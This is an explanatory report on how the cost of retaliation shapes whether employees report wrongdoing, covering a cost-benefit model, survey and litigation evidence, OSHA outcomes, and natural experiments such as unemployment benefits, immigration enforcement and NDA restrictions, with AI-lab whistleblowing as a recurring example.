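# Retaliation costs and whistleblowing: how the threat of punishment shapes what insiders report

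## What does an insider weigh before reporting wrongdoing?

A whistleblower is someone inside an organisation who reports wrongdoing or serious danger to a person or body able to act on it. Employees see things in their daily work that auditors, regulators and investors would have to look for, so much law enforcement depends on whether employees speak up. Many stay silent, often because they expect their employer or colleagues to punish them.

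Most whistleblowers try their own organisation first, and *Effects of External Whistleblower Rewards on Internal Reporting* (Iwasaki, 2018) illustrates this with a case at the drug company Pfizer. An employee found that the company was marketing its drug Bextra for uses that the US Food and Drug Administration had declined to approve on safety grounds. He raised this inside the company, but the marketing continued. He then sued under the False Claims Act, a US statute that lets a private person bring a fraud claim on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. Pfizer settled for $2.3 billion, and he received about $51.5 million. Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed 22 employees who had brought such suits against their drug-company employers, and 18 of them had reported internally before going to court.

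### Reports and retaliation

A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or serious danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. The usual academic definition, from Near and Miceli (1985), covers present or former members who disclose "illegal, immoral, illegitimate practices" under their employer's control (quoted in Sussek, 2023, *Minority Whistleblowers*). The definition should also include danger, because a dangerous act can be lawful. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives the example of a company that releases an AI model after its safety tests show that the model can give effective help in making biological weapons.

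An internal report goes to someone within the organisation, such as a manager or a compliance department. An external report goes to a regulator, a court, another outside body or the public. A reporting channel is the route a report takes, including the people who receive it and the rules for what happens next.

Retaliation is any harm a person suffers because they reported wrongdoing. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which sets minimum protection for whistleblowers in the member states, lists fifteen forms of it and also counts threats and attempts. Familiar forms include dismissal, demotion and lost pay. Employers may also blacklist the person by agreeing, formally or informally, to keep them out of an entire industry. An employer may sue, for example for defamation or disclosing trade secrets, though the directive requires penalties for vexatious suits. Colleagues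 may shun the person without being told to by management, and the law can do little about it.

American regulators define retaliation partly by its power to deter. *Know Your Rights*, a guide from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces over 20 US whistleblower laws, describes an adverse action as one that would dissuade a reasonable employee from raising a concern. Even a small action can qualify. In the guide's example, a worker tells her employer that she has called OSHA about a fire hazard, and a few days later the employer refuses her a shift swap while still allowing everyone else to swap.

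### The decision as an inequality

Economists treat the choice as a comparison of expected benefit with expected cost. A person reports when

*pB* > *qL* + *k*

where *p* is the chance that somebody acts on the report, *B* the value the person puts on that action, *q* the chance of retaliation, *L* the loss that retaliation would cause, and *k* the effort of reporting. The product *qL* is the retaliation cost. All five are the person's own estimates, made beforehand. A company that never punishes anyone will still get silence if its staff believe otherwise.

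*p* seems to matter about as much as *q* and *L*, though discussions of whistleblowing tend to focus on those two. In a survey of 12,000 workers in 16 countries, one in three of those who knew of misconduct did not report it (Institute of Business Ethics, *Bullying and sexual harassment go unreported as employees fear retaliation*, 2024). Of those who kept quiet, 34% feared for their job and 34% expected no corrective action. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) found a similar balance among people who did report. Fear of retaliation was present in at least 43% of their cases and doubt that anyone would act in at least 40%. Their sample consists of well-known whistleblowers whose reports got through, so it shows what such people had to overcome but can't show how many others each worry silenced.

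*B* can include several motives. Beri and Baker found a moral motive in at least 87% of cases, a grudge in at least a third, and some prospect of money in 27%. In Iwasaki's model, the moral part is a loss the employee feels when the company harms other people and avoids if someone prevents the harm. Any reward the law offers adds to *B*.

The chance of retaliation, *q*, is the chance that the employer learns who reported multiplied by the chance that it then retaliates. Anonymous channels lower the first, but only as far as people trust them. In Sussek's survey, 58% of respondents expected their identity to come out after an anonymous report, and about 27% had seen or experienced such a case.

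*L* covers everything the person would lose, from wages and shares to friends at work and the next job. It is smaller when the person has a better outside option, meaning what they would have to live on without the job. Two colleagues who run the same risk of dismissal can therefore face very different retaliation costs. Sussek points out that minority employees tend to have weaker safety nets and fewer job opportunities, so the same dismissal harms them more. Beri and Baker expect the personal loss to be high at companies that train advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because the careers are lucrative and the field is tight-knit.

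Even if nobody retaliates, an insider has to gather evidence, find the right office and work out what the law covers. This effort is *k*. The Institute for Law & AI notes that even with a lawyer's help, an American employee often can't predict whether judge-made protections will apply. Iwasaki argues that *k* is larger for external reports, because regulators have limited staff and want better evidence than a compliance department does, and that evidence takes time to collect. This would help explain why most people report internally first.

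Each reporting channel thus has its own *p*, *q*, *L* and *k*, and a person will choose the one whose benefit most exceeds its cost, or stay silent if no channel's benefit does. The European Union's directive reflects similar reasoning. It encourages people to report internally first where the organisation can deal with the breach effectively and they see no risk of retaliation. It also protects people who go straight to the public if they have reasonable grounds to think a report to the authorities would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success.

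### The reporting threshold

Suppose that *B* grows in proportion to how serious the wrongdoing is, so that *B* = *bs*, where *s* is seriousness and *b* is how much the person cares about each unit of it. Putting this into the inequality and dividing by *pb* gives the reporting threshold, the least serious wrongdoing that this person is willing to report:

*s\** = (*qL* + *k*) / (*pb*)

The threshold rises with the retaliation cost and falls as action becomes more likely. It differs from person to person, so the same incident may be worth reporting for one member of a team and not for another. The formula assumes that *q* and *L* stay the same however serious the wrongdoing is. But an employer with more to hide may retaliate more harshly, in which case an insider may report a minor case and not a serious one.

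A hypothetical engineer at an AI developer earns $300,000 a year. If the company dismissed her for reporting, she would expect to lose $150,000 over six months without a salary and to forfeit $1 million of equity, so her loss *L* is $1.15 million. If she puts the chance of retaliation at 20%, her retaliation cost is $230,000. Suppose she would also pay $10,000 to avoid the effort of reporting, and she sees a 30% chance that her report will lead to action. She will report only if *B* exceeds $240,000 / 0.3 = $800,000, meaning that stopping the wrongdoing is worth more to her than $800,000 of her own money.

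| Situation | Retaliation cost *qL* | *B* needed before she reports |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $230,000 | $800,000 |
| *q* halved to 0.1 | $115,000 | about $417,000 |
| *L* halved to $575,000 | $115,000 | about $417,000 |
| *p* doubled to 0.6 | $230,000 | $400,000 |

Halving the chance of retaliation and halving the loss have the same effect. Doubling the chance that her report leads to action helps slightly more than either, because it also makes the effort of reporting more likely to produce a result. Her shares make up most of what she could lose. Another six months out of work would add only $30,000 to the cost of retaliation, while a guarantee that she keeps her shares would reduce it by $200,000.

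*q* and *L* matter equally only if she finds a one-in-ten chance of losing $1.15 million no worse than a one-in-five chance of losing $575,000. Anyone averse to risk prefers the second gamble. For such a person, $230,000 understates the deterrent, and a measure that caps the loss works better than one that makes retaliation rarer by the same factor. People in this position may also not calculate at all. Beri and Baker's impression was that whistleblowers were often highly distressed, and that this probably affected their decisions. The inequality is therefore best used to show whether each factor encourages or discourages reporting.

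Raising *p* may also do more than the table suggests, because *p* and *q* can move together. Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, models reporting in Britain's National Health Service and assumes that punishment follows whenever managers decline a report, and never when they uphold it. Then *q* equals 1 − *p*, and the inequality becomes

*p* > (*L* + *k*) / (*B* + *L*)

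If the engineer values action at $1 million and *q* is fixed at 0.2, she needs a 24% chance of action for reporting to be worthwhile. Under Ercole's assumption, she needs about a 54% chance, and a higher chance of action also lowers her risk of retaliation.

In Ercole's model, managers judge a report largely by how many colleagues back it, and legal protection for the whistleblower gives those colleagues no more reason to do so. Ercole concludes that protection can increase the number of reports without increasing the number that managers uphold. But when managers are certain to refuse a report, *p* is zero, and under the model's own condition nobody would report if doing so took any effort, however strong the protection. The extra reports would then have to come from people who overrate their chances or who value speaking up for its own sake.

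### What a report tells its recipient

The person who receives a report usually can't see whether the wrongdoing happened. The report's informativeness is how far it should change that person's belief, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. Let *h* be the recipient's belief before any report, *t* the share of guilty cases in which someone reports, and *f* the share of innocent cases in which someone does. After a report, the belief should be

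*ht* / (*ht* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, the recipient starts with a 10% suspicion, so 100 are guilty and 900 innocent. Insiders report in 30% of the guilty cases (*t*) and, by mistake or for gain, in 2% of the innocent ones (*f*), which produces 30 true reports and 18 false ones. A report therefore raises the recipient's belief in guilt from 10% to 30/48, or about 63%. The size of the increase depends on the ratio of *t* to *f*, here 15 to 1.

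If fear of retaliation halves both rates, the recipient gets 15 true reports and 9 false ones. Each report is as reliable as before, with a 63% chance of being true, but reports now reveal only 15 guilty cases instead of 30. Silence is also slightly less reassuring, because the chance of wrongdoing when nobody has reported rises from 7.4% to 8.7%.

The outcome is worse if fear halves only the true reports. That leaves 15 true reports and 18 false ones, so the chance that a given report is true falls to about 45%. A recipient who acts only when wrongdoing is more likely than not would have acted on all 48 reports before but will now act on none, so the 15 true reports that insiders still make also have no effect. Insiders who notice this will lower their estimate of *p*, which raises the reporting threshold again.

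Fear could in principle have the opposite effect. If it halved only the false reports, a report would raise belief to about 77%, and some threat of retaliation would be a useful filter. Economists take this possibility seriously, and *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati 2016) bases its model on the personal losses whistleblowers suffer and the risk that a reward will encourage false reports. Understanding how retaliation affects reporting therefore requires knowing which reports it suppresses as well as how many, and a count of reports can help only with how many.

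## What happens to people who report?

Researchers use different data to measure the two parts of the retaliation cost, the chance of retaliation *q* and the loss *L*. Employee surveys give rough values for *q*. Court files and public records contain more information about *L*, but mostly for people who sued.

### Complaints and retaliation in surveys

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), an American association for compliance staff, has surveyed employees about misconduct since 1994. For its latest US survey, ECI (2025) questioned more than 2,800 employees in 2023. Of those who had seen misconduct, 64% reported it, and 49% of those who reported it said they had experienced retaliation. ECI (2023) found a similar retaliation rate worldwide, at 46%.

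ECI's US retaliation rate has swung widely. ECI's *Global Workplace Survey* reported that the rate doubled from 22% in 2013 to 44%, and the Office of Internal Audit and Ethics' *Workplace Retaliation* (2022) cites an ECI figure of 79% for 2020. It is hard to believe that retaliation itself more than tripled in seven years and then fell to 49% in three. ECI changed its retaliation questions over this period, which is why it publishes no global trend from before 2020. Part of the swing may come from those changes, so the 49% is more useful as a rough estimate of how common retaliation is than as evidence that it has declined.

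People in ECI's survey also decide for themselves what counts as misconduct, which leaves out anyone who didn't recognise it. *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints* (Weil, Costa and Schneider, 2026) uses a survey of retail and food-service workers that measures breaches of labour law more directly. Violations affected 38% of workers, and 31% had experienced serious ones involving the minimum wage, overtime or unpaid time. Of the workers with violations, only 26.5% complained, mostly to managers, and 1.4% went to a state or federal agency. Out of 1,000 such workers, about 380 experience a violation, 100 complain to somebody and five go to a government agency.

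Weil and colleagues attribute the gap partly to fear of retaliation. They also found that unionised workers complained to the government at eight times the rate of other workers. A union could plausibly have this effect because it can defend a member against dismissal (lowering *q*) and knows where to send a complaint (lowering *k*, the effort of reporting). But this is an association, and unionised workplaces may differ in other ways, such as how well workers know their rights. The base rate is also low, so even eight times 1.4% would be only about 11%.

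The data come from the Shift Project, a research group based at Harvard. An earlier study from the same project, *Compliance and the Complaint Gap* (Schneider, Kuhlman and colleagues, 2024), gives more detail on what followed a complaint. The researchers used Facebook and Instagram advertisements to recruit hourly workers at 98 large retail and food companies in California. The sample had 980 people with jobs and 74 who had recently left one and were unemployed. The questionnaire asked about events, such as working off the clock, without calling them violations, and the researchers then compared the answers with the law. Among the employed workers, 91% had experienced at least one violation in the past year. Only 22% of those affected had complained to anyone, even counting a word to a colleague.

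Of the employed workers who complained, 53% said that retaliation followed. It was mostly milder than dismissal, as one would expect among people who still had the job:

- 23% said their employer cut their hours.
- 22% got worse tasks and 19% worse schedules.
- 17% faced disciplinary action.
- 15% missed a raise or promotion.

Cutting an hourly worker's hours reduces their pay, and a supervisor can do it without giving a reason. Among workers who complained, only 32% agreed that it had improved their own working conditions, while 44% disagreed. Those who stayed silent seem to have expected this, since their most common reason, given by 39%, was that a complaint would achieve nothing.

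### What False Claims Act whistleblowers lost

The fullest evidence on *L* concerns people who sued under the False Claims Act, the US anti-fraud statute that rewards successful whistleblowers. Earlier evidence was limited. A 2010 study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales covered 17 employee whistleblowers, 82% of whom lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their duties changed significantly. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, began with 5,138 suits from 1994 to 2012 and obtained court documents for 1,926. They then searched a professional networking site and a commercial database of public records for the employees who had sued.

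The results come from samples of different sizes. The retaliation figures cover 897 employees who had reported internally before suing, the career histories cover 89 people, and the public records cover up to 1,168. The main estimate of financial loss compares 86 whistleblowers with 86 colleagues.

About 61% of the 897 employees said in their suits that the company ignored their report, 10% that it tried to cover up the problem, and 6% that it opened an internal investigation. Companies that fixed the problem would rarely appear among these suits, because their employees had less reason to sue.

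Of the 897 employees in Dey and colleagues' data, 505 (56%) were dismissed and 275 (31%) described no retaliation. Another form of response was quitting, at 11%, while 24% described harassment and 15% threats. The published figures for dismissal and no retaliation are lower, at 37% and about 20%, because they are shares of 1,355 entries, and one person could list several forms of retaliation.

Many of the 89 people with online profiles recovered their careers. All had worked at publicly traded companies, and on average they started a new job 1.1 years after leaving the accused firm. 52% moved to a job as good as or better than the old one, 10% moved to a worse one, and 21% became self-employed. The remaining profiles had too little information to judge. About 35% changed industry. Their most recent job began on average eight years after they sued, and in that job 58% were at least as well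 placed as before and 12% were worse off. These figures have no comparison group, and many people improve their position over eight years anyway. People whose careers collapsed may also be less likely to keep a public profile.

To measure financial effects, the researchers matched each whistleblower with a colleague of similar age, and preferably the same gender, who had held a similar job at the same firm at the same time. They subtracted the change in the colleague's finances from the change in the whistleblower's over the same years after the suit. This removes the effect of anything that affected both, such as a recession or trouble at the company. It can't remove differences in temperament, and the researchers didn't know whether the colleague had also been aware of the fraud.

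Whistleblowers had 7.3% less income than their colleagues over the first year, 8.1% less over five years and 8.6% less over ten, or about $5,500 to $6,500 a year. In the first year they were also 7.7 percentage points more likely to face a court judgment or a lien, which is a creditor's claim on property. Over five and ten years that difference shrank to about two points. Bankruptcies didn't rise. The income losses were among ordinary employees and middle managers. The study included only six senior managers, too few to say much about them.

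"Income" here is the median income of the neighbourhood where the person lives, because the researchers had no pay data. A pay cut therefore doesn't show up if the person stays in the same house, and a move to a cheaper town for an equally good job counts as a loss. Across all 1,168 whistleblowers, neighbourhood income hardly changed, from $75,592 in the year before the suit to $75,556 in the year after. The estimated loss therefore depends on the 86 pairs, and it may partly reflect colleagues moving to better neighbourhoods while the whistleblowers stayed put.

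The measure also largely misses wages lost between jobs. A gap of 1.1 years costs about $56,000 at $50,600 a year, the pay of a median employee at a listed company in 2018. Adding $6,500 a year for ten years brings the total to roughly $120,000, a crude but more realistic value of *L* for an ordinary employee who loses the job.

Dey and colleagues compared the loss with an expected reward of about $140,000, which they calculated by multiplying an 18.5% chance of settlement by an average settlement of $3.8 million and a typical share of 20%. But that average seems to include courts and years with no settlements. If so, the calculation counts the chance of failure twice. Settlements in the full sample came to $18.3 billion, or about $3.6 million for every suit filed, and 20% of that is roughly $710,000. Neither average describes the usual outcome, because a few very large settlements raise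 both. About 73% of the employees' suits produced no settlement, so most whistleblowers in the sample bore the loss and received no reward. Those who did receive one waited four years on average.

The social results were milder. The researchers found no significant difference between whistleblowers and their colleagues in divorces, traffic violations or legal offences, which they examined partly because earlier work had linked stress to such events. The divorce comparison used less data because not every state publishes filings. The study gives some reassurance about divorce and legal trouble, but little information about how the experience felt, because public records don't cover depression, anxiety or lost friendships.

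### How retaliation complaints end

A legal remedy could reduce *L* by restoring a lost job or lost pay. In the United States, many workers take retaliation claims to OSHA, the safety regulator, which hears both sides, interviews witnesses and decides whether there is reason to believe that retaliation occurred. Under OSHA's main statute, which covers workplace safety, a finding for the worker doesn't restore the job by itself. The case then goes to government lawyers, who decide whether to sue the employer, as the law firm Conn Maciel Carey explains in *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*.

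OSHA's latest breakdown of outcomes covers fiscal year 2023, when 3,649 retaliation cases ended. OSHA dismissed 2,154 of them (59%), and workers withdrew 562 (15%). Another 868 were settled, and OSHA upheld only 23. The remaining 42 left OSHA's process before it reached a decision. The merit rate, which is the share of cases upheld or settled, was therefore 24%, and it stayed between 24% and 27% every year from 2018 to 2023. Employees who filed under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and said they had been punished for reporting fraud at listed companies, did worse in 2023, with favourable outcomes in 19 of 114 cases (17%).

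These figures leave out most people who contact OSHA, because the agency screens complaints and opens cases for only some. In fiscal 2025, it received 14,125 complaints and opened 3,352 cases, or about 24%. If the 2023 merit rate still held, roughly six in every 100 complaints would end in the worker's favour. Many of the rest concern matters outside the agency's remit, so this isn't the success rate for valid claims. The share was similar early in the pandemic, when the National Employment Law Project (NELP) counted 1,744 complaints of retaliation related to COVID-19 between April and early August 2020, and OSHA had opened investigations into one in five.

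The agency's whistleblower programme has also shrunk, from 145 full-time posts in 2023 to 114 in 2026. The agency's 2027 budget request would move 38 of the remaining posts, and all cases outside workplace safety, to a new Office of Civil Rights. The average age of pending cases still fell, from 187 days in 2024 to 151 in 2025.

The merit rate is a poor guide to how often retaliation happens. Retaliation is hard to prove, so OSHA may dismiss a complaint even when the employer did retaliate, and an employer may settle a weak claim to avoid the expense of fighting it. The rate is a better guide to how much employees can rely on the remedy, and someone deciding whether to report would be unwise to assume that a complaint to OSHA will recover what they lose.

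### Who is missing, and what counts as retaliation

Among people who reported, the share who said that retaliation followed varies less than one might expect from such different groups:

| Source | People counted | Share describing retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Employees worldwide who reported misconduct | 46% |
| ECI | US employees who reported misconduct, 2023 | 49% |
| Schneider and colleagues | Employed Californian service workers who complained, 2024 | 53% |
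| Schneider and colleagues | The same, but unemployed after leaving the job | 67% |
| Dey and colleagues | False Claims Act plaintiffs who first reported internally, 1994–2012 | 69% |

All of these figures come from people who chose to report, which biases any estimate of the loss from retaliation. Suppose 100 colleagues know of the same fraud, and each expects a $60,000 benefit from reporting, $10,000 of effort, and a 20% chance of retaliation. Half of them would lose $50,000 if they suffered retaliation, so their expected retaliation cost is $10,000 and they report. The other half would lose $500,000, so their expected retaliation cost is $100,000 and they stay silent. A researcher who follows the whistleblowers will measure an average loss of $50,000, although the average potential loss across all 100 colleagues is $275,000. The modest losses of False Claims Act whistleblowers may therefore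 be a poor guide to the losses of people with more at stake, such as someone with valuable unvested shares at an AI developer.

This reasoning assumes that people judge their own risk correctly. If some people report because they underestimate the risk, their losses could be worse than what their silent colleagues feared. The Californian survey offers slight evidence of this. Among workers who complained, 19% were given a worse schedule in retaliation, while only 9% of those who stayed silent had worried about that. But many of the silent workers thought complaining was pointless, so they may never have considered the risk of retaliation.

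People also drop out of the data after reporting. A survey of current employees misses those the employer dismissed, which may explain why the retaliation rate was higher among unemployed Californians, though at most 23 of them had complained. The False Claims Act study may miss the whistleblowers who suffered least. Roughly 2,500 suits from its period remained under court seal, some probably because the whistleblower still worked for the accused company and had persuaded the judge to keep the case secret.

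Self-reports can also overstate retaliation, because a person who has complained may see a connection where there is none. ECI's *2023 Global Business Ethics Survey Report* (2023) states that it measures retaliation as employees perceive it. In shops and restaurants, hours and schedules change constantly. If 15% of all workers had their hours cut for ordinary reasons over the same period, a rate of 23% among those who complained would point to an effect of only eight percentage points. The Californian study has no such baseline. Plaintiffs have a further reason to describe a dismissal as retaliation, since it may strengthen their case. Self-reports can understate retaliation too, because an employee may never learn that a manager blocked a promotion or gave a bad reference.

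## Do more people report when retaliation costs less?

Surveys of whistleblowers can show how retaliation harmed them, but not how many of their colleagues stayed silent for fear of it. To estimate that number, researchers need cases where the harm from retaliation changed while the amount of wrongdoing stayed roughly the same. Most of the cases they have found come from American workplace safety, where complaints are common enough to measure changes in reporting.

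### The trouble with comparing firms

The obvious method is to compare firms where retaliation is common with firms where it is rare. But firms that punish whistleblowers may also break more rules. Consider two hypothetical factories of the same size:

| | Factory that tolerates complaints | Factory that punishes them |
|---|---|---|
| Violations a year | 20 | 60 |
| Share that workers report | 20% | 10% |
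| Reports a year | 4 | 6 |

Workers at the second factory are half as likely to report a violation, but they file more reports. A researcher who saw only the bottom row would conclude that retaliation encourages reporting.

The problem also appears in complaints to OSHA, which Grittner and Johnson (2020) compared across counties and industries in *Complaint-Driven Enforcement of Labor Regulations*. Complaints were usually more frequent where workers had suffered more injuries the year before. But as the Hispanic share of the workforce rose, the injury rate went up and the complaint rate went down. Hispanic workers are more likely than others to fear that contact with the government could get them or someone close to them deported. An inspector who relied on complaints would have missed some of the most dangerous workplaces.

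Researchers can make a better comparison when the law or benefits change suddenly. As in the False Claims Act study, they can compare changes in reporting, rather than its level, between the affected workplaces and the rest. This removes any lasting difference between the two groups. However, employers may also behave differently once workers become more willing to report. Because the number of reports is the number of violations multiplied by the share that workers report, a change in reports can reflect a change in either or both.

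### Unemployment benefit and safety complaints

Dismissal harms workers less when unemployment benefits are generous. *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021), the central study on this question, uses this fact. American states set their own benefit levels and change them at different times. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos treated large increases as reductions in *L*, the loss from retaliation, and counted the safety complaints that employees filed with OSHA about individual facilities.

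A hypothetical worker earns $800 a week and expects to spend 20 weeks looking for a job if her employer dismisses her. With a benefit of $320 a week, she would lose $9,600. If the state adds $40 a week, an increase of an eighth, she would lose $8,800, which is a twelfth less. The increase doesn't help with retaliation that leaves her in the job, such as worse shifts or harassment. It may also lower *q*, the chance of retaliation, a little, because American employers generally pay more unemployment tax when more of their former workers claim, so higher benefits make dismissals more expensive.

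Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that complaints, violations and penalties all rose after benefits did. The effects appeared mainly in firms with weaker employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where the researchers expected retaliation to be more likely. This fits the idea that people compare the costs and benefits of reporting, because a smaller *L* matters more where *q* is high, and not at all where workers see no risk of retaliation. But firms with weak controls probably also have more violations to complain about, so anything that encouraged complaints would have its largest effect there.

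More generous benefits could also raise complaints without making anyone more willing to speak up, if workers became less careful because losing the job mattered less and so committed more violations. The rise in recorded violations doesn't settle whether this happened, because inspectors find more violations when they visit more workplaces. An earlier draft, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, concluded that benefit increases did not drive misconduct. It took the extra violations and penalties as a sign that the additional complaints had merit. If benefits did affect misconduct, they might well reduce it, since employers who expect more complaints have more reason to fix hazards. The measured rise in complaints would then understate how much more willing workers had become to report.

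The extra complaints may also have come from people who were leaving anyway. Someone who expects to be laid off next month has little to fear from dismissal. A higher benefit doesn't change how much retaliation would hurt that person, so this explanation works only if more people were leaving when benefits were higher. Higher benefits give workers little reason to quit, because those who quit usually can't claim them. But if states tended to raise benefits when local employers were cutting jobs, departing workers could account for some of the increase.

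The way researchers count complaints is also a weakness. Sussek points out that earlier work, including the study by Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, relied mainly on cases that had led to an inspection, enforcement or retaliation. OSHA is more likely to inspect after a signed complaint than after an anonymous call. Better benefits might therefore raise the count by leading some workers to sign complaints they would otherwise have made anonymously. Those workers would still be responding to a lower retaliation cost, but they wouldn't be making new reports.

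Sussek avoided this problem by obtaining all complaints to OSHA. To reduce the chance that misconduct itself had changed, Sussek studied a very short event, Pride Month, which brings favourable attention to LGBTQ+ people every June. Sussek expected it to affect complaints most in counties where federal discrimination law did not yet explicitly protect LGBTQ+ employees, because those employees had more to fear from their employers. Complaints in those counties rose in June relative to counties where the law did protect them. Employers rarely change machine guards or fall protection for a single month, so an increase in hazards is unlikely to explain the rise.

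Sussek also ran a survey experiment, randomly assigning people to answer in April or in June. LGBTQ+ respondents in the June group were more willing to report misconduct than those in the April group, and less worried about retaliation, their reputation and public hostility. Stated willingness is weaker evidence than actual complaints, but here the two are consistent.

### How large the effect might be

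The earlier draft of the benefits study estimates that a law preventing all job losses among whistleblowers would raise complaints by 36.9%. This figure is extrapolated from much smaller changes, and the abstract of the published article doesn't repeat it. For the hypothetical worker above, it would mean using her response to an $800 reduction to predict her response to eliminating a loss twelve times as large. If complaints rose in proportion to the reduction in loss, a $40 increase in weekly benefit would raise them by about 3%.

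Reports may not rise in proportion as *L* falls. A small reduction in *L* brings in people who were already close to reporting. The next reduction will bring in as many only if enough others are nearly as close, and we can't learn that from small changes in benefits.

Even at face value, a 36.9% increase in reporting would leave most people silent. In Weil and colleagues' survey, only about five of every 380 workers with a violation went to a government agency, and the increase would raise that to about seven. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different workers and laws, but it suggests that fear of losing the job explains only a small part of why people don't go to regulators. Other retaliation, doubt that anyone will act and the effort of complaining would have to explain much of the rest.

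### When complaining becomes more dangerous

The same reasoning predicts fewer reports when retaliation becomes more likely or more harmful. North Carolina's cut in unemployment benefits is one test of this, and immigration enforcement is another. In 2005, immigration agents posing as OSHA officials told construction workers at an air force base in Goldsboro, North Carolina, to attend a compulsory safety meeting, then arrested undocumented workers who came. Grittner and Johnson found that complaints to OSHA then dropped substantially at North Carolina workplaces with many Hispanic workers but hardly changed at those with few.

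Grittner and Johnson's main test uses Secure Communities, a programme that counties joined at different times between 2008 and 2013. When local agencies arrested someone, they had to share the person's fingerprints with the federal immigration service, which then decided whether to start deportation. Grittner and Johnson measured how complaints changed when a county joined, and whether they changed more in industries with a larger Hispanic workforce. A local recession that hit every industry equally would therefore not affect the result. They focused on agriculture, construction and manufacturing.

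Secure Communities reduced complaints by at least 18% in workplaces where all workers were Hispanic, relative to workplaces with no Hispanic workers, while injuries rose by at least 16%. Because injuries rose, safer workplaces can't explain the fall in complaints. If injuries are a fair measure of danger, complaints relative to danger fell by about 29% (0.82 / 1.16 ≈ 0.71), so the complaint figures alone understate how many workers kept silent.

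Grittner and Johnson argue that employers spent less on safety once they realised that workers were less likely to complain. OSHA recorded more violations at the affected workplaces, and a switch to inexperienced new workers didn't explain the injuries. They reached the same conclusion in a later version, *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* (2021). In the 2020 version, the effects on complaints and injuries disappeared entirely at unionised workplaces, where the union could help workers complain anonymously. *Immigration Enforcement Undermines Worker Health and Safety* (2025), a summary of the research by the Californian workers' safety group Worksafe, more cautiously describes union members as "largely shielded".

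This study measures both complaints and injuries by counting the inspections that followed them. Grittner and Johnson write that a complaint nearly always leads to an inspection, but later OSHA data suggest that fewer than half do. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Racial Disparities Affect the Processing of Whistleblower Complaints* (2025) describes research into whether OSHA's response depends on the racial composition of the workplace. A constant difference would distort the simple comparison between workplaces, but the Secure Communities estimate would be affected only if OSHA's behaviour changed when a county joined.

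The study measures how people respond to expected harm from reporting in general, since the government, not the employer, carries out deportations. But employers can use deportation to retaliate, as when a supervisor threatens to call the immigration authorities. A vineyard worker near Bakersfield told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that nobody would report anything under such a threat. Immigration enforcement may also make it harder for workers to find another job, since earlier research found that it reduced employment among people likely to be undocumented.

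### Laws against retaliatory dismissal

Under the American doctrine of at-will employment, an employer can dismiss a worker for any reason unless the law makes an exception. From the 1970s, courts in many states adopted the public policy exception, which bars employers from dismissing people for doing what public policy protects. A case in 1973 extended it to workers who claim compensation for an injury, and one in 1981 extended it to whistleblowers. One state had the exception in 1970, 15 by 1980 and 42 by 1990.

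In *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022) compared states as they adopted a legal exception that protects workers from retaliatory firing. Injury and illness rates fell by 11–13%, starting the year after adoption. Fatal injury rates in the United States fell by 41% between 1980 and 1994, and they estimate that the exception accounts for about 14% of that decline, or roughly six of the 41 percentage points.

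They measured injuries rather than reports, which is useful because a law that works may leave the number of reports unchanged. Suppose protection doubled the share of violations that workers report at the second factory in the earlier example, from 10% to 20%, and the factory responded by cutting its violations from 60 to 30. Workers would still file six reports a year, although the factory had become much safer.

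However, the improvement may not come from whistleblowing. Injury claims raise an employer's insurance premiums, so protecting workers who file claims also gives the employer a reason to prevent injuries. Johnson and colleagues looked separately at protections that state legislatures had passed. Protections for whistleblowers seemed to reduce injuries, though the result depended on the method, while those for compensation claims had no detectable effect. This is weak evidence that whistleblowing mattered.

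Penalties made a clearer difference. Statutory protection reduced injuries more in states with larger penalties for employers that violated it. Under the public policy exception, a dismissed worker can sue for punitive damages as well as lost pay, but an employer that violates the anti-retaliation section of OSHA's main statute faces no fine. A legal right to report does little to lower *q* if an employer pays little for retaliating.

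The exception also reduced injuries more at unionised employers, even though union contracts often already forbid unfair dismissal. Johnson and colleagues suggest that unions tell members about their rights and help them file claims, so employers take the threat of a claim more seriously.

### Contracts that forbid criticism

A person who speaks out may also be sued for breaking a contract. A non-disclosure agreement forbids them to reveal certain information, and a non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticise the company. Beginning in 2019, California, New Jersey and Illinois stopped employers from using such contracts to hide illegal conduct at work. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, studied what then happened to reviews on Glassdoor, a website where workers rate their employers.

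Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the average rating fell by about 6% and mentions of harassment rose by 24%. Reviewers wrote about 8% more on the drawbacks of their jobs but no more on the advantages. Negative information increased most in industries where non-disclosure agreements were common.

Reviewers also became less likely to hide parts of their identity. This is better evidence of reduced fear than the lower ratings, because worse workplaces would also attract more criticism but wouldn't obviously make critics more willing to identify themselves. Conditions may have improved. An early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that safety and other working conditions got better after states limited these contracts.

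A Glassdoor review isn't usually a report to someone who can act on it. But an earlier version of the study, *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2022), also found a rise in work-related complaints to federal agencies. Journalists seem to have received more information too. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found that companies covered by such laws were the subject of more news stories, and that the coverage was more negative in tone. The increase was mainly at large employers that the media already followed closely.

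It's harder to say which part of the laws had these effects. As Sockin and colleagues note, the three states strengthened protection against retaliation at the same time, so workers faced less risk of both being sued and being punished at work. The laws also followed the #MeToo movement, which had increased public discussion of harassment. Comparing these states with others accounts for the national trend, but not for any extra attention to harassment in the states that chose to legislate.

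### Whether people expect anyone to act

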